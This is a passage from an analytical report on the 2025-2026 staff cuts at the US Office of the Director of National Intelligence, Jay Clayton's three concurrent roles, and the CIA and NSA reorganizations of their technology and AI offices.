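Headcounts can also take time to reflect lost capacity. According to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, some employees stayed on after the 2025 reorganization abolished their jobs and were labeled "excess to need".

### Where the cuts fell

The cuts fell unevenly. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026) reported in July that the National Counterterrorism Center, ODNI's largest component, had lost few people, although ABC News' sources had expected heavy losses there. The National Intelligence Council lost about 20 people, including senior officers for Russia, China and Europe.

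Will Ruger, who headed mission integration and effectively led the council, went on administrative leave in June. *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described this as part of the wider effort to shrink ODNI. The two units that were supposed to absorb the cyber threat center's work thus lost their leader within a year. It is unclear how much of that work survived.

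It is also unclear what happened to the office of the IC CIO, which matters most for technology standards. Its size before and after the cuts is not public. Press reports named analysts, front-office staff and counterterrorism officers, but reporters are more likely to notice the removal of a senior Russia analyst than of someone who maintains data standards. The lack of reports is therefore only weak evidence that the office was spared. It may depend on borrowed engineers, as much of ODNI depends on borrowed staff, which would make it vulnerable because Pulte sent more people back to their home agencies than he fired.

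The post of chief AI officer for the community may be vacant too.

### Clayton's three jobs

The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton on 28 July by 51 to 47, along party lines. He had been a federal prosecutor and chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Before that, according to ODNI, he helped lead the corporate practice and cybersecurity group at a large law firm. He said he wanted a "streamlined" organization, so his appointment did not signal a return to a staff of 2,000.

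*Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Clayton removed a team Gabbard had set up to declassify old files, stopped plans for a firing range and a private dining room, and restricted executive travel. He also fired several officials, reassigned others and brought in a new chief operating officer. None of the changes it lists concerns networks, cloud computing or AI. Clayton does not seem to have dropped Gabbard's technology effort, but he has not clearly adopted it either.

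Clayton has also asked some officers to come back after his predecessors sent them to their home agencies, according to NBC News' sources, who did not know how many. This is some of the best evidence that the cuts went too far, because Clayton works for the president who ordered them and has little reason to exaggerate the damage. But it doesn't show whether he wants technology staff back or only analysts.

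On 4 October Trump gave Clayton a second job, leading an AI task force that the president calls the "Super Intelligence Force". Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, the advisers who had previously led much of the White House's AI work, had left or were leaving by the end of June. Clayton's role extends well beyond the intelligence agencies' use of AI to domestic technology and economic policy. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, reported mostly positive reviews of his work and said that the task force was focusing on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly.

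Clayton's third job came in November. *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) reported that he would serve as acting national cyber director, the White House official who coordinates cybersecurity policy. He will hold the post until the Senate confirms Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, who will advise him in the meantime.

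These jobs could help the modernization effort because a DNI often needs other departments to act, and the task force gives Clayton regular access to two people important to the effort. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026) listed among its members Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Department of War, and Scott Kupor, whose personnel office has to create the reserve of AI experts. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff, so Clayton can take a deadlock to them directly. Gabbard could not count on that access because the White House often left her office out of important discussions.

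But the jobs also make Clayton a reviewer of his own office's work. The DNI helps write the AI risk strategy and the testing methods, which both go to the national cyber director. If officials had not finished these documents by late November, Clayton could be both helping to write them and receiving them. Davies would be more independent of ODNI, though not of the Department of War, the DNI's partner on both documents.

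As DNI, he also needs AI companies to share their security weaknesses voluntarily. But he is looking for ways to hold them to the law as head of the task force, so a company's lawyers may well advise it to tell him less.

The most obvious problem is that Clayton, as a DNI with three jobs, has limited time for the effort. On Sunday 22 November, Clayton appeared on three television programmes to explain that month's outages, and warned on CNN of more "glitches, gaps, interruptions in service" as organizations modernize. Clayton has to delegate most of the technical work, but ODNI now has half as many people to do it.

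### The CIA reorganizes its technology offices

CIA director John Ratcliffe announced the agency's reorganization at the end of June 2026. The Directorate of Digital Innovation became the Directorate of Mission Systems, which concentrates on cybersecurity, data and infrastructure. It gave up offensive cyber operations and open-source intelligence. Offensive cyber became a core mission within the agency's Center for Cyber Intelligence, according to SC Media's *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing* (2026).

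The division makes sense for a modernization effort. A directorate that both attacks foreign networks and maintains the agency's own will tend to put its best people on the attacks, which are more exciting and produce quicker results. The new directorate has less reason to leave old servers unpatched. But specialists who break into networks know how intruders think, so the CIA will need to keep the two groups talking.

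The CIA also created an Office of Corporate Partnerships as a single point of contact for companies. By mid-September, the office had already dealt with Amazon, Google, Dell and SpaceX, according to *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026). The office should help a startup that doesn't know whom to call at the CIA, but it helps the wider intelligence community less. If every intelligence organization opened a similar office, the startup would face 18 points of contact. Under NSPM-11, the DNI is expected to help make purchasing faster across all 18 organizations.

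Collins presented these changes as part of the agencies' response to NSPM-11. That seems doubtful for the CIA, because Ratcliffe announced its reorganization less than four weeks after the president signed the memorandum on 5 June. Planning to move staff, budgets and responsibilities normally takes longer than that. The CIA had probably been working on the changes already and used the memorandum as an occasion to announce them.

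Ratcliffe is also unlikely to wait for common standards. He said, "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*). If ODNI's rules on AI arrive late, the CIA will probably have already built its systems, and changing them will cost more than following the rules from the start.

### The NSA's new mission centers

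The NSA planned to start a larger reorganization in October 2026 and finish it in January 2027. It is creating new mission centers, including one for AI. The agency had chosen the directors by mid-September but had not named them publicly, and they still had to submit plans for their organizations.

The AI risk strategy and testing methods, which the NSA director shares responsibility for, were due on 3 October, and some of the people working on them may have been changing bosses that month. The NSA also has to rewrite its requirements for encryption products by the end of December. A center with a clear mission and its own director could speed up this kind of work later, but reorganizations usually slow work down at first.

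It is unclear how the new center relates to the existing AI Security Center, which runs the security partnerships with companies. If the NSA merges them, companies will deal with the same organization that develops AI for spying. Some might be uncomfortable with this, although the NSA has combined attack and defense for decades.

ODNI does not appear to have directed either reorganization. Ratcliffe announced the CIA's himself. The NSA's director answers to the Secretary of War, so the DNI could not have ordered the NSA's reorganization alone. Collins also named DIA among the agencies that plan to expand their use of AI, and again described no instruction from ODNI. ODNI did launch the repository of authorizations and issue the reciprocity policies.

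The agencies' own plans may still serve the same aims. But the CIA and the NSA could each settle on their own way of labeling data, testing models and granting access, and ODNI would later have to make the two compatible. Smaller agencies might then copy whichever large agency they work with most, leaving the intelligence community without common standards.

### Can a smaller ODNI do the work?

Supporters of the cuts argue that ODNI had become a layer of bureaucracy above agencies that already knew their jobs. In ODNI (2025), Gabbard said the office had "more than doubled in size" and was hindering its own mission. Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, said Congress had meant ODNI to be a lean organization that used small staffs to coordinate. He has proposed capping the office at 650 full-time employees.

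Some critics of the cuts agree that ODNI could be smaller. John Sipher, a 28-year CIA veteran who thinks the government should dismantle ODNI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that shrinking it was right but "this isn't the way to do it" (*New acting intel czar Bill Pulte starts trimming staff as Trump urged*, 2026). Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the two congressional intelligence committees, saw room for "responsible reductions". They warned in a June letter that more large cuts could endanger ODNI's mission and that an acting director should not make them.

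Others were harsher. Beth Sanner, a former ODNI deputy director who briefed Trump on intelligence in his first term, said the office was "on life support already". Julia Curlee, a former CIA analyst who worked in Trump's White House until 2025, said nobody had explained what ODNI should be "other than it should be smaller". Her criticism is fair, because without a decision about what ODNI should stop doing, the remaining staff inherit the tasks of those who left.

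The argument for shrinking ODNI because it duplicates the agencies' work is weaker for technology than for analysis. ODNI can duplicate the CIA's work by writing its own assessment of a foreign army, and cutting the analysts who do this may save effort. But the modernization effort is supposed to remove duplication among the agencies, such as ten of them separately testing the same mapping program. No agency is responsible for preventing this, so a smaller ODNI could easily reduce duplication at headquarters while increasing it among the agencies.

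The president and Congress have also kept adding work. In June 2026, two memorandums and two orders on quantum technology gave the DNI new tasks, and Cotton's committee has approved a bill that would add more. Supporters of both the bill and the cap have not publicly explained which of the 650 people would do the added work.

ODNI might not need many people to set technology standards and check that agencies follow them. A few experts can write a standard, especially if the agencies lend them engineers. Checking takes more people. Suppose ODNI checks each of the other 17 organizations against 20 important standards once a year. If each of those 340 checks takes two people one week, the total is 680 weeks of work, or about 15 people working full time. That is about 2 percent of the staff of even Cotton's smaller office.

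ODNI's total headcount therefore matters less than whether it has those 15 people. The Pentagon's experience suggests they would be worth having, since the two offices that auditors faulted over shared security records fixed their problems after someone checked. No inspector general is known to have published a similar review of how well ODNI enforces its technology standards or how the cuts affected that work.

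Sending borrowed staff home may have done more harm than one would expect from the totals. An NSA engineer on loan to ODNI knows which deadlines the NSA can meet and whom to call when it misses one. ODNI can't easily replace that knowledge by hiring from outside. But someone who will return to the NSA in a year may not want to press it very hard. It would probably work better to have permanent staff as inspectors and borrowed staff writing standards than the other way around.

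Clayton's access to the president may make up for some of the lost staff, because an agency head is more likely to comply with a request from someone the president trusts. But Clayton can make only a limited number of these requests, and someone at ODNI first has to notice that an agency has fallen behind.
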